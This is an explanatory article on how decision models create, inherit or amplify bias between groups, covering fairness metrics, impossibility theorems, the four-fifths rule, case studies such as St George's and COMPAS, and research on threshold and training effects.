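# Biases that algorithmic decisions create: proxies, poor data and badly specified fairness constraints

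## How a decision model learns, and how unfairness between groups is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer model's decisions, or the decisions people make on its advice, affect different groups, such as men and women. Lenders, courts, employers, hospitals and colleges use such models to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial, or which students an adviser should call. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish statistical bias, in which a system errs consistently in one direction, from the senses that US courts use, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law usually forbids unequal treatment. Disparate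 impact means, roughly, that a neutral-looking rule falls disproportionately on a protected group. Evidence of bias in any of these senses usually includes a comparison of numbers between groups, and those numbers depend on a fairly long series of choices.

### From loan records to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the stages of a loan-approval system that predicts which applicants will fail to repay. The lender first chooses whose records to collect, such as residents of the state where it operates or people who have applied for loans before. It will get records for only some of them. These past records are the training data. Each record contains features, which are the information about a person that the model uses as input (income, occupation, debt history, number of credit cards),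 and a label, which is what the model learns to predict. Here the label records whether the borrower defaulted. In other systems it records a past decision, such as a loan officer's yes or no, so the model predicts what the officer would have decided rather than whether the applicant would have repaid.

The lender's staff then clean the records, for instance by estimating missing credit histories and grouping detailed job titles into broad categories. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, they train the model on 600 of 1,000 records, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and keep 300 unused until a final test. Training starts with a formula that turns features into a number between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly compares the results with the labels and adjusts the formula to reduce the average error across everyone in the training data. The calculation does not include how the errors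 are divided between groups unless someone adds a term for it.

The model outputs a score, which is an estimated probability of default. The lender refuses loans to applicants who score above a threshold, which depends on how much a default loses compared with how much a repaid loan earns. If the amounts are equal, the lender breaks even at a score of 50%. If a default loses twice as much, the break-even score is one third. The lender in this example uses 50%. It then applies the model to new applicants, who may not resemble the people in the old records.

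### Counting correct and incorrect decisions

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. For simplicity, the model gives only two scores, 70% and 20%, and the lender flags everyone with the higher score as a bad risk and refuses them. Suppose also that we know whether each applicant would have repaid, which a real lender can't know about the people it refuses.

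| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have defaulted (true positive) | 42 | 14 |
| Flagged, would have repaid (false positive) | 18 | 6 |
| Not flagged, would have defaulted (false negative) | 8 | 16 |
| Not flagged, would have repaid (true negative) | 32 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The usual measures of group fairness are all ratios between cells of this table.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
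|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would default ÷ everyone | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate (for refusal) | flagged ÷ everyone | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | flagged repayers ÷ all repayers | 18/50 = 36% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
| True positive rate | flagged defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 42/50 = 84% | 14/30 = 46.7% |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | flagged repayers ÷ all flagged | 18/60 = 30% | 6/20 = 30% |

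Among applicants who would have repaid, those in group A are about four times as likely to be turned away as those in group B. The model also fails to flag more than half of group B's defaulters, so they get loans. Yet a flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 70% of flagged applicants in each would have defaulted.

Researchers have names for different kinds of equality between groups. "Statistical parity", or "demographic parity", means that the groups have equal selection rates. "Equalized odds", or "error rate balance", means that they have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. "Predictive parity" means that the same share of flagged people in each group were rightly flagged. Authors differ on which outcome counts as "positive", so it helps to check each paper's definition. Suresh and Guttag treat repayment as positive, so their false negative is an applicant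 who was refused but would have repaid. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, counts success as positive, so its false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list.

No single measure suits every use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes matching the measure to the harm. If a screening test leads only to a second look, the people it misses matter most. If the decision is detention, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. The measures also need different data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that anyone can compare selection rates from the decisions alone, while error rates require reliable knowledge of what was true. The lender could already calculate its selection rates,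 but to calculate its false positive rates it would have to guess whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Calibration and the impossibility results

Calibration within groups measures the fairness of the scores themselves. It requires that, in every group, 70% of the people given a score of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The lender's model meets this requirement. Of the applicants who scored 70%, 42 out of 60 in group A and 14 out of 20 in group B would have defaulted. Of those who scored 20%, 8 out of 40 in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B would have defaulted. A loan officer who knows an applicant's score therefore learns nothing more about the risk by also knowing the applicant's group.

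The model is therefore calibrated, but its error rates differ widely between groups. The same was true of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica's report showed that it was calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, and that one finding followed from the other.

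Her argument needs only the table. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate, and PPV for the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. In a group of any size, a fraction p × TPR are true positives. Each true positive brings with it (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the fraction who are truly negative, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

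The false positive rate is 1 × 0.43 × 0.84, or 36%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.467, or 8.6%, for group B. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the model makes no false positives. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, the recidivism rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was certain at any threshold with predictive parity.

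Conversely, suppose a different model flagged the same shares of group B as of group A, 84% of defaulters and 36% of repayers. It would flag about 25 of the 30 defaulters in group B and about 25 of the 70 repayers. Half of the people refused in group B would then have repaid, against 30% in group A, so a flag would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions: the average score of people who are truly positive should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who are truly negative. The lender's scores fail both balance conditions, since repayers average 38% in group A and 24% in group B, and defaulters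 average 62% and 43%. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. This limit applies to any method of scoring, including a human judge assigning scores by hand. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that, with unequal base rates, any two of statistical parity (equal selection rates), equal error rates and calibration conflict.

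These theorems rule out full equality on both measures, but they do not prove that every step towards one is a step away from the other, as people often assume. A better model can narrow the gaps in error rates without making calibration worse. If the lender obtains more informative features, for example, its two scores might become 90% and 10%, still calibrated in both groups. The two groups' false positive rates would then fall to 10% and 3.6%, and their true positive rates would rise to 90% and 75%. Both gaps would shrink by more than half.

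*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a general rule for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. The rule adds up the miscalibration between groups and the gaps in average score, each weighted by how many people it affects and how far the groups overlap there. This total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between positives and negatives. For the lender's first model, the error is 0.18 and group A makes up 62.5% of defaulters and 41.7% of repayers, so the total is 0.0375. The improved model has an error of 0.09, which halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one component of the total to another, and an adjustment that reduces accuracy increases the total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, however, so a small total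 doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the impossibility applies when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the same output. They instead require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decision based on it to have equal error rates, and they derive the conditions under which a single threshold for everybody achieves both. On the COMPAS data, their method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Chouldechova's formula implies that such a solution still violates predictive parity. The method also needs features informative enough for a solution to exist.

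Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that if gaps of up to five percentage points are acceptable, many combinations of error rates and predictive values remain possible when base rates differ by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for selections that met all three conditions. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese loan customers, where about 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, such a selection existed at every list length they tried. For a German-language test in Ukraine, where the rural and urban base rates were 27% and 9%, none existed. Their search used the true outcomes, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn to make a fair selection where one exists. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, were less hopeful. They kept calibration exact and required only that a weighted sum of the error rates match between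 groups, but the two goals still mostly conflicted. The findings differ partly because the two papers relaxed different conditions.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test of unfairness in US practice is cruder than any of this and uses only selection rates. Under federal hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the men's rate is below the 48% threshold.

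Fairness researchers now use the ratio well beyond hiring, under the name "disparate impact ratio", as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. The lender approves 40% of group A and 80% of group B, so its ratio is 0.5, which clearly fails the test. The result can depend on comparing approvals rather than refusals. A lender that refused 4% of one group and 1% of another would pass easily, because its approval rates would be 96% and 99%, even though it refused the first group four times as often. The test also doesn't account for base rates or for who would have repaid.

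The 80% line is losing its official standing in employment law. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) violate the Constitution, and in December the commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers remain liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argued in July. The line's use as a research convention does not depend on the guidelines.

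### The usual explanation

None of these measures shows where a gap came from. People usually blame the data. Suresh and Guttag call it a "common refrain" that machine-learning systems behave badly when their data are biased, an idea often shortened to "bias in, bias out". Training consists of matching labels, so a model that matches the labels of an unfair loan officer will refuse the people the officer refused. But Suresh and Guttag object that the choices made in building and using a model can also do harm. If the data fully explained a gap in the model's decisions, the records should already contain a gap in the same direction and of about the same size, which anyone with both sets of figures can check.

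## What it means for a bias to be new

Comparing the gap between groups in a model's decisions with the gap in its training data shows whether the model inherited a bias, amplified one or produced a new one. Suppose a lender's records show default rates of 30% in one group and 20% in another. A model that flags 30% and 20% of new applicants from those groups has inherited the gap. If it flags 35% and 15%, it has amplified the gap. If it flags 20% and 30%, the bias is new because it runs against the other group. A gap would also be new if the records had shown none. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same possibilities, saying that training data and training objectives can "induce, propagate, or magnify" biases. These terms describe where a gap came from, and an inherited gap can be just as unfair as a new one.

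### A program that copied its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early and fairly clear case of inherited bias. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the aim was to save work and remove inconsistencies in how staff chose. Franglen studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program relied on surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

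Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so 60 is about one-eighth of the number of interviews it gave.

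The editorial concluded that Franglen's work was "not introducing new bias" and only reproduced the bias of the selectors. The high correlation supports this but doesn't prove it, because two sets of grades can correlate at 95% and still differ somewhat in the average gap between men and women. The editorial does not give each group's interview rates under the panel and under the program, which are needed to settle the point, so the program could have amplified the selectors' bias to some extent.

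St George's also looked better than other London schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. According to the editorial, such figures mean little without the proportion among applicants. The same caution applies to any claim about where a bias came from, because the conclusion depends on what one compares the decisions with.

### The choice of baseline

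Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers from each of two groups, A and B, and 25 in each group have a default on file. Before lending, its loan officers had marked 30 people in group A and 20 in group B as doubtful. The lender trains a model to predict the defaults on file, with the officers' marks as one of the features. The marks are so useful for prediction that the model flags exactly the people the officers marked.

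| Baseline | Group A | Group B | Verdict on the model's 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (defaults on file) | 25% | 25% | New bias |
| Earlier human decisions (marked as doubtful) | 30% | 20% | Inherited bias |
| True outcomes (including defaults that the lender failed to record) | 29% | 26% | Bias amplification |
| Wider population (default rate if every adult borrowed) | 22% | 26% | New bias, in the opposite direction |

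All four verdicts are correct. Comparing the model with the officers shows whether it treats group A worse than they did. The labels are the better baseline for finding out whether training created a gap in the outcome the model was meant to predict. True outcomes show whether the gap reflects a real difference in repayment. The wider population matters if the lender plans to offer loans to people unlike its past customers.

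The same thing happens with real models. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences that paired occupations with "he" or "she". Their score is positive if the model ties gender to occupation more strongly than the baseline does, and negative if less strongly. The model's choices of pronoun given the occupation scored +0.037 against English Wikipedia, part of the text on which the underlying model was trained, and the same choices scored −0.125 against US labour statistics for 2016. The negative score hid a general preference for "he", which strengthened the link with gender in some occupations and weakened it in others.

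### Calculating amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's score for a set of decisions is:

BiasAmp = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

Here |A| is the number of groups, |T| is the number of outcomes that the model predicts, and the sum runs over every pairing of a group a with an outcome t. The term y equals 1 if a and t occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise. The term Δ is the share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome minus the share who have it according to the labels. An increase counts as amplification if the outcome was already more common in the group than average, and a decrease counts if it was not.

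Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the idea with photographs of 40 women and 40 men, some of whom are painting. The model's predictions below are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Painting, according to the labels | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Painting, according to the model | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| P(a and t), against P(a) × P(t) | 0.375 > 0.25 | 0.125 < 0.25 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
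| Δ | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Contribution to the sum | +0.15 | +0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.25, and dividing by two (two groups times one outcome) gives 0.125. With two groups and one outcome, the score is half the amount by which the gap has widened, here from 50 percentage points to 75. For a model that also predicts people's gender, a second version of Δ measures how much the activity in the picture changes that prediction.

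Separating these two effects was one improvement on the earlier measure of Zhao and colleagues (2017), which was based only on how often a gender and an object appeared together in the predictions. In their photographs, men made up 70% of the people with keyboards according to the labels and 83% according to the model. The increase came from predicting "man" too often in pictures of keyboards, so a better object detector would not have fixed it. In pictures of men, the model predicted keyboards less often than it should have.

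The older measure also did not account for how common each group was. Men were 56% of the people in pictures with ovens, so it classed ovens as associated with men, although men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection. When the model exaggerated the real association, between women and ovens, the measure recorded this as a 0.10 reduction in bias. The new definition of y corrects this. Zhao and colleagues also counted only positive associations. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, a model predicts the outcome for nobody in a group where 20% have it and for everybody in a group where 67% have it. The older measure is zero in this case, while the new one is 0.178.

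The new measure works poorly, however, when the data contain no disparity to amplify. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are painting, and the model predicts painting for 70% of the women and 30% of the men. Neither group is associated with painting in the labels, so y is 0 for both. The contributions of −0.20 and +0.20 cancel, so the score is zero despite a new gap of 40 points. The score can also mislead when a model reverses a gap. In the original table, a model that predicted painting for 50% of each group would score −0.25, while one that predicted it for 25% of women and 75% of men would score −0.5. The second model scores lower even though it has introduced a new bias. Detecting new bias therefore requires looking at the gaps in the labels and the predictions as well as the score.

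A bias amplification score near zero does not mean that a model is fair, because the formula treats the labels as correct. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS reoffending scores at nearly every threshold, even though the scores' false positive rates differ by race.

### Where a bias enters

Other classifications sort biases by cause. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) summarises an influential one proposed in 1996 by Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers, and usually predates the system, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the tools and methods, such as a small screen that hides some options, a faulty random-number generator or a crude formula for a complex concept. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when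 the instructions are written and some users can't read.

The categories overlap. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. Stinson points out that one could call this pre-existing bias, because the inequality existed before the app, or technical bias, because the app needed certain phones, or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who would use it.

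A disparity can also arise without any training data. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then failed to hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order put these pupils at a disadvantage only when the boards used it to decide who got a teacher first.

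Suresh and Guttag give a finer division that follows the stages of building and using a system.

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example from Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The records are accurate, but the world they describe is unfair | Models of word meaning associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few people or cases of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, come from the US and 1% from China |
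| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor measure of the real quantity, or a worse one for some groups | A factory records more mistakes at the site that it monitors most closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same information means different things | General language tools misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training worsen results for some people | Compact models keep common patterns and lose rare ones |
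| Evaluation bias | The test data conceal poor results for a group | Dark-skinned women were 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard collections of faces |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a purpose it wasn't built for | Courts use predictions of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people generate the data, and the other four arise while they build, test and use the model. You cannot tell from either classification whether the resulting gap is inherited, amplified or new. Historical bias often leads to an inherited gap, but a model can also amplify the gap, and measurement bias can create a gap in the labels or hide one.

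### Testing "bias in, bias out"

In June 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He was explaining why a tool for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. The tool had learned mostly from pictures of white people, LeCun said, and the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. That may well be right about the tool. As a general explanation of unfairness, though, "bias in, bias out" depends on an argument with two premises:

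1. A model only reproduces patterns in its training data.
2. The training data hold all the patterns relevant to its decisions.
3. Therefore, any unfairness in its output was already in the data.

Premise 1 holds under strict conditions. In *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021) proved that two standard kinds of model, given accurate data, have an average error of zero in every group if they use the right variables and the right mathematical form, even if one group is much smaller or has worse outcomes. But when they fitted a straight-line model to accurate data that followed a curve, with no variables missing, it overestimated one group by 0.38 on average and underestimated the other by the same amount.

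In *Unfair AI*, Haider, Clifton and Zhou (2022) produced a gap in selection rates from data that had none. They generated artificial college applicants in two groups of equal size, with a quarter of each group qualified and every label correct. In the privileged group, test scores separated qualified from unqualified applicants almost perfectly. In the other group, only school grades were informative, and they were less reliable. The model, which was not given group membership, selected 21.1% of the privileged group and 15.4% of the other.

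Those figures imply that the model admitted about 84% of the qualified applicants in the privileged group and only 40% in the less privileged group. It also admitted more unqualified people from the less privileged group, but not enough to close the gap. When three quarters of each group were qualified, the gap reversed, to 78.3% for the privileged group and 85.6% for the other, because the model admitted 61% of the unqualified applicants in the less privileged group. When the features were equally informative for both groups, the gap almost disappeared.

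This is a new bias when measured against the labels, but its size depended on the method. With a quarter of applicants qualified, a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests) selected 21.7% of each group, but its false positive rate was 2% for one group and 9% for the other. Adding features also reduced the gap in selection rates, but the gap in false positives remained.

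A model can also reproduce a real pattern and still be unfair to individuals. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams in 2020, UK authorities used a model to adjust teachers' grades. It relied heavily on each school's past results, so a pupil could not get an A* if nobody at the school had ever had one. On average, the model lowered teachers' grades for pupils at state schools in poor areas and raised them for pupils at private schools. Stinson argues that the training data were not at fault, since they included every school's exam record. Those records reflected a real pattern across schools, but they did not show that a particular pupil in 2020 fell short of an A*.

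Premise 2 is weaker still, because records leave things out. Fu and colleagues worked out what happens when a linear model lacks a relevant variable:

gap in average error = β × (s × d₁ − d₂)

Suppose a lender's model includes income but not savings. Then β is the effect of savings on true creditworthiness, d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the groups in average income and average savings, and s is how much savings typically rise with each extra unit of income. Say each $1,000 of savings adds one point to creditworthiness, and group B averages $4,000 more in savings than group A. If group B's higher income predicts only $1,000 of that difference, the model will rate group B three points too low relative to group A. In one simulation of risk scores, leaving out a variable made the scores about 18 percentage points too low for one group and 18 too high for the other. The average error across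 everyone stayed close to zero, so a check on the overall average would have missed these errors.

A defender of "bias in, bias out" can reply that these are faults of data too, since the lender should have recorded savings and Street Bump should have collected reports from poorer neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable point about causes, and it covers most problems of sampling and measurement. But it changes what "bias in" means. Data can now count as biased without containing the unfair gap, so comparing the model with its records may not reveal the problem. And if data count as biased whenever one group's features are less informative, as they were in Haider and colleagues' experiment, "bias in, bias out" becomes nearly true by definition.

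The broad meaning also groups together faults that need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women poorly also adds more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the new records, like the old ones, are labelled with ratings by people who undervalue women.

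Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objects to the slogan for a different reason. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), she argues that a model's design contributes to harm in its own right. Researchers can test this by holding the data fixed and changing something else. Wang and Russakovsky trained image models repeatedly on the same data and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable from run to run, while false positive gaps and amplification often varied a great deal. The data cannot explain these differences, because every model learned from the same data. Hooker's examples include the length of training and differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few records.

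Her argument is partly practical. Fixing the data requires knowing in advance which characteristics will matter and having reliable labels for them throughout the dataset. *Bias in the Machine*, an article on AI ethics that discusses her work, describes these conditions as rarely met. Changing the design may be easier than collecting all that information. But the effects of data and design can be linked. A compact model does worse on rare patterns partly because the data contain few examples of them, and Suresh and Guttag note that a more balanced sample could help there as well. A developer could then narrow the gap by changing either the model or the data.

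## How thresholds and training widen gaps between groups

Bias amplification can happen even when the records are accurate and the scores are calibrated, because a lender or a court usually has to turn a score into a yes or no. Suppose two groups apply for loans. In group A, half the applicants have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 55% chance. In group B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 45% chance. On average, 62.5% of group A and 52.5% of group B would repay, a gap of 10 points. The lender's model gives each applicant the right score, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50%. It therefore approves all of group A and half of group B, a gap of 50 points.

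The cut-off widens the gap because it turns a 55% chance into a yes and a 45% chance into a no. Many applicants in both groups are close to the cut-off, but group A's are just above it and some of group B's are just below. The same happened with the calibrated loan model in the first section, where default rates of 50% and 30% became refusal rates of 60% and 20%.

### What the cut-off adds

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an extreme example. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and its model's only input is the applicant's sex. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that every woman is rejected and every man is hired. If the company follows these predictions, the 2-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

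They call the difference between the rounded decision and the score the "margin complement". It is 1 minus the score for someone above the cut-off, and 0 minus the score for someone below it. If the scores are calibrated, then:

gap in decisions = gap in outcomes + gap in average margin complement

In the loan example, the average margin complement is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 in group A and 0.5 − 0.525 = −0.025 in group B. The difference is 0.40, which accounts for the other 40 points.

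Counting errors gives the same 40 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses this method for the automated scoring of work by students who are learning English. There, the model amplifies the gap when it gives more undeserved high scores to other students and more undeserved low scores to the learners. In the loan example, 37.5% of group A get a loan and default, compared with 20% of group B, a difference of 17.5 points. In group B, 22.5% would have repaid but are refused, compared with nobody in group A, a difference of 22.5 points. The two differences add up to 40.

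A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If everyone in one group had a 90% chance of repaying and everyone in the other had a 60% chance, a lender with a 50% cut-off would approve them all. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on where the cut-off falls in each group's range of scores. Better information usually reduces the effect, because it moves scores closer to 0% or 100%, where rounding changes them little.

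Plecko and Bareinboim also analysed real data, separating the direct effect of race from effects that run through other characteristics. Using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, they supposed that doctors would keep the half of patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to get this care, and the cut-off increased that effect. Effects through other characteristics, such as age and diagnosis, made them more likely to get it. In the COMPAS data, using a 50% cut-off, they found that rounding contributed markedly to every type of effect. Separating the types of effect assumes that the data include the relevant common causes, but the basic sum of scores and margin complements does not.

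### Weak evidence and a common outcome

Rounding has its largest effect when the features contain little information. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large it is for an ideal model, one that makes the fewest possible errors. They assumed that the features follow bell curves and are independent of one another once the outcome is known. Write p for the base rate and D for the distance between the average positive case and the average negative case, measured in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The share of cases that the model predicts to be positive then exceeds the true share by:

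B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

When p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, β is −2.20, since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Then Φ(−1.95) = 0.026 and Φ(−2.45) = 0.007, so B = 0.25 − 0.0065 − 0.005, or about 0.238. The model classifies 98.8% of cases as positive, although only 75% are.

This happens because positives are so common and the features so weak that even a case with the features of a typical negative has a 73% chance of being positive. The model is right about 75.1% of the time, hardly better than predicting positive for everyone. With D = 2, the same formula gives 78.6% predicted positive. With a base rate of 1/2, there is no excess of predicted positives at any value of D, because false positives and false negatives cancel.

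The formula's predictions are fairly close for real data that only roughly fit its assumptions. In a diabetes dataset with a base rate of 66% and a distance of 1.15, it predicts an excess of about 9 points, and Leino and colleagues measured 8. They conclude that this excess is unavoidable if the model is already as accurate as possible, because any correction would add errors.

The measure compares the positive and negative classes, not groups of people. It can be applied to groups if the model can tell them apart and the formula holds within each. Suppose 75% of one group and 50% of another are positive, with D = 1/2 in both. The model would predict that 98.8% of the first group and 50% of the second are positive, so the gap would grow from 25 points to about 49. If the features did not reveal group membership, the model could not apply a different base rate to each group, and this calculation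 would not hold.

### Too much weight on weak features

Training can also produce errors that an ideal model would not make. Programs often train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weight of every feature in small steps to reduce the error. Leino and colleagues generated data in which exactly half the cases were positive. Each class had one informative feature pointing towards it, but many weak features all pointed towards the positive class. A weak feature's average differs between the classes, but its values vary so much that it is a poor guide to any one case.

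When the training data were limited, gradient descent gave the weak features too much weight. Each had a small effect, but together they pushed many negative cases above the threshold for a positive prediction. With 1,000 weak features, the model classified about 74% of cases as positive instead of 50%. The skew grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data, which brought the weights closer to their correct values. Some other methods of fitting similar models produced less skew on the same kind of data, so the training method caused at least part of it.

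This comparison is also between classes, but the same fault could widen a gap between groups if the weak features were unevenly distributed among them. If a lender's model gave too much weight to dozens of minor signs of default, such as the applicant's type of phone contract, it would overestimate the risk of default for a group in which those signs were common. It could even create a gap in scores between groups with equal default rates, which would be a new bias.

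### Controlled experiments with images

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested training more directly by building data with a bias they could set exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures, including Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), and labelled a random half of the kinds "positive" and the rest "negative". They then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. They trained neural networks to predict the label and measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's formula, repeating the main experiments with 20 random assignments of labels.

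When inversion was equally common in both classes, they found no amplification, as expected, because inversion gave no information about the class. But the formula can miss new gaps in such data, as described earlier, so a score of zero does not rule them out. At intermediate levels of bias, the networks consistently amplified it. When inversion identified the class perfectly, amplification was impossible because the gap was already as large as it could be.

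Hall and colleagues varied the network's capacity by changing the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Bias amplification was lowest at medium capacity and higher on either side. They suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion. A large one can detect both the object and the inversion, and training may then use the inversion to make its predictions more confident.

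Other experiments support the idea that the ease of recognising the group matters. Amplification was strong early in training, when the networks did badly on pictures that went against the usual pairing of class and group, and it fell as they learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks, so that inversion was the label and the kind of object was the group, the networks at first reduced the bias instead. The researchers also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much stronger than the class picture.

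This suggests that, in decisions about people, amplification is more likely when sex or ethnicity is easy to infer from the features and the outcome is hard to predict. Both conditions probably hold for many loan and hiring decisions. However, the experiments covered only images, with two classes and two artificial groups.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proves a related result for linear models that inherit bias from past ratings. If ratings of job applicants are too high for men and too low for women by the same amount, the bias a model picks up depends on how much more male or more female an application can be made to look to the model. A model may therefore copy more of the unfairness in its labels when groups are easy to recognise, and then add to it.

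### Theory and other kinds of model

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias" to mean a gap in error between groups, not a gap in selection rates. It compares the gap under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. Suppose separate models have average errors of 10 and 14 in the two groups, while a shared model has errors of 11 and 19. The gap grows from 4 to 8, so the amplification is 8/4 = 2. Any value above 1 means the shared model widens the gap.

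Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for these errors in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and in a version that imitates neural networks of different sizes. A shared model can amplify the gap between groups even when they are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. As in Hall and colleagues' experiments, there may be a best penalty strength or a best time to stop training to limit this amplification. Some gaps in error remain however many parameters the model has. Subramonian and colleagues checked the formulas against artificial data and coloured pictures of digits. Real neural networks are not linear, so the theory may leave out some of the ways they amplify bias.

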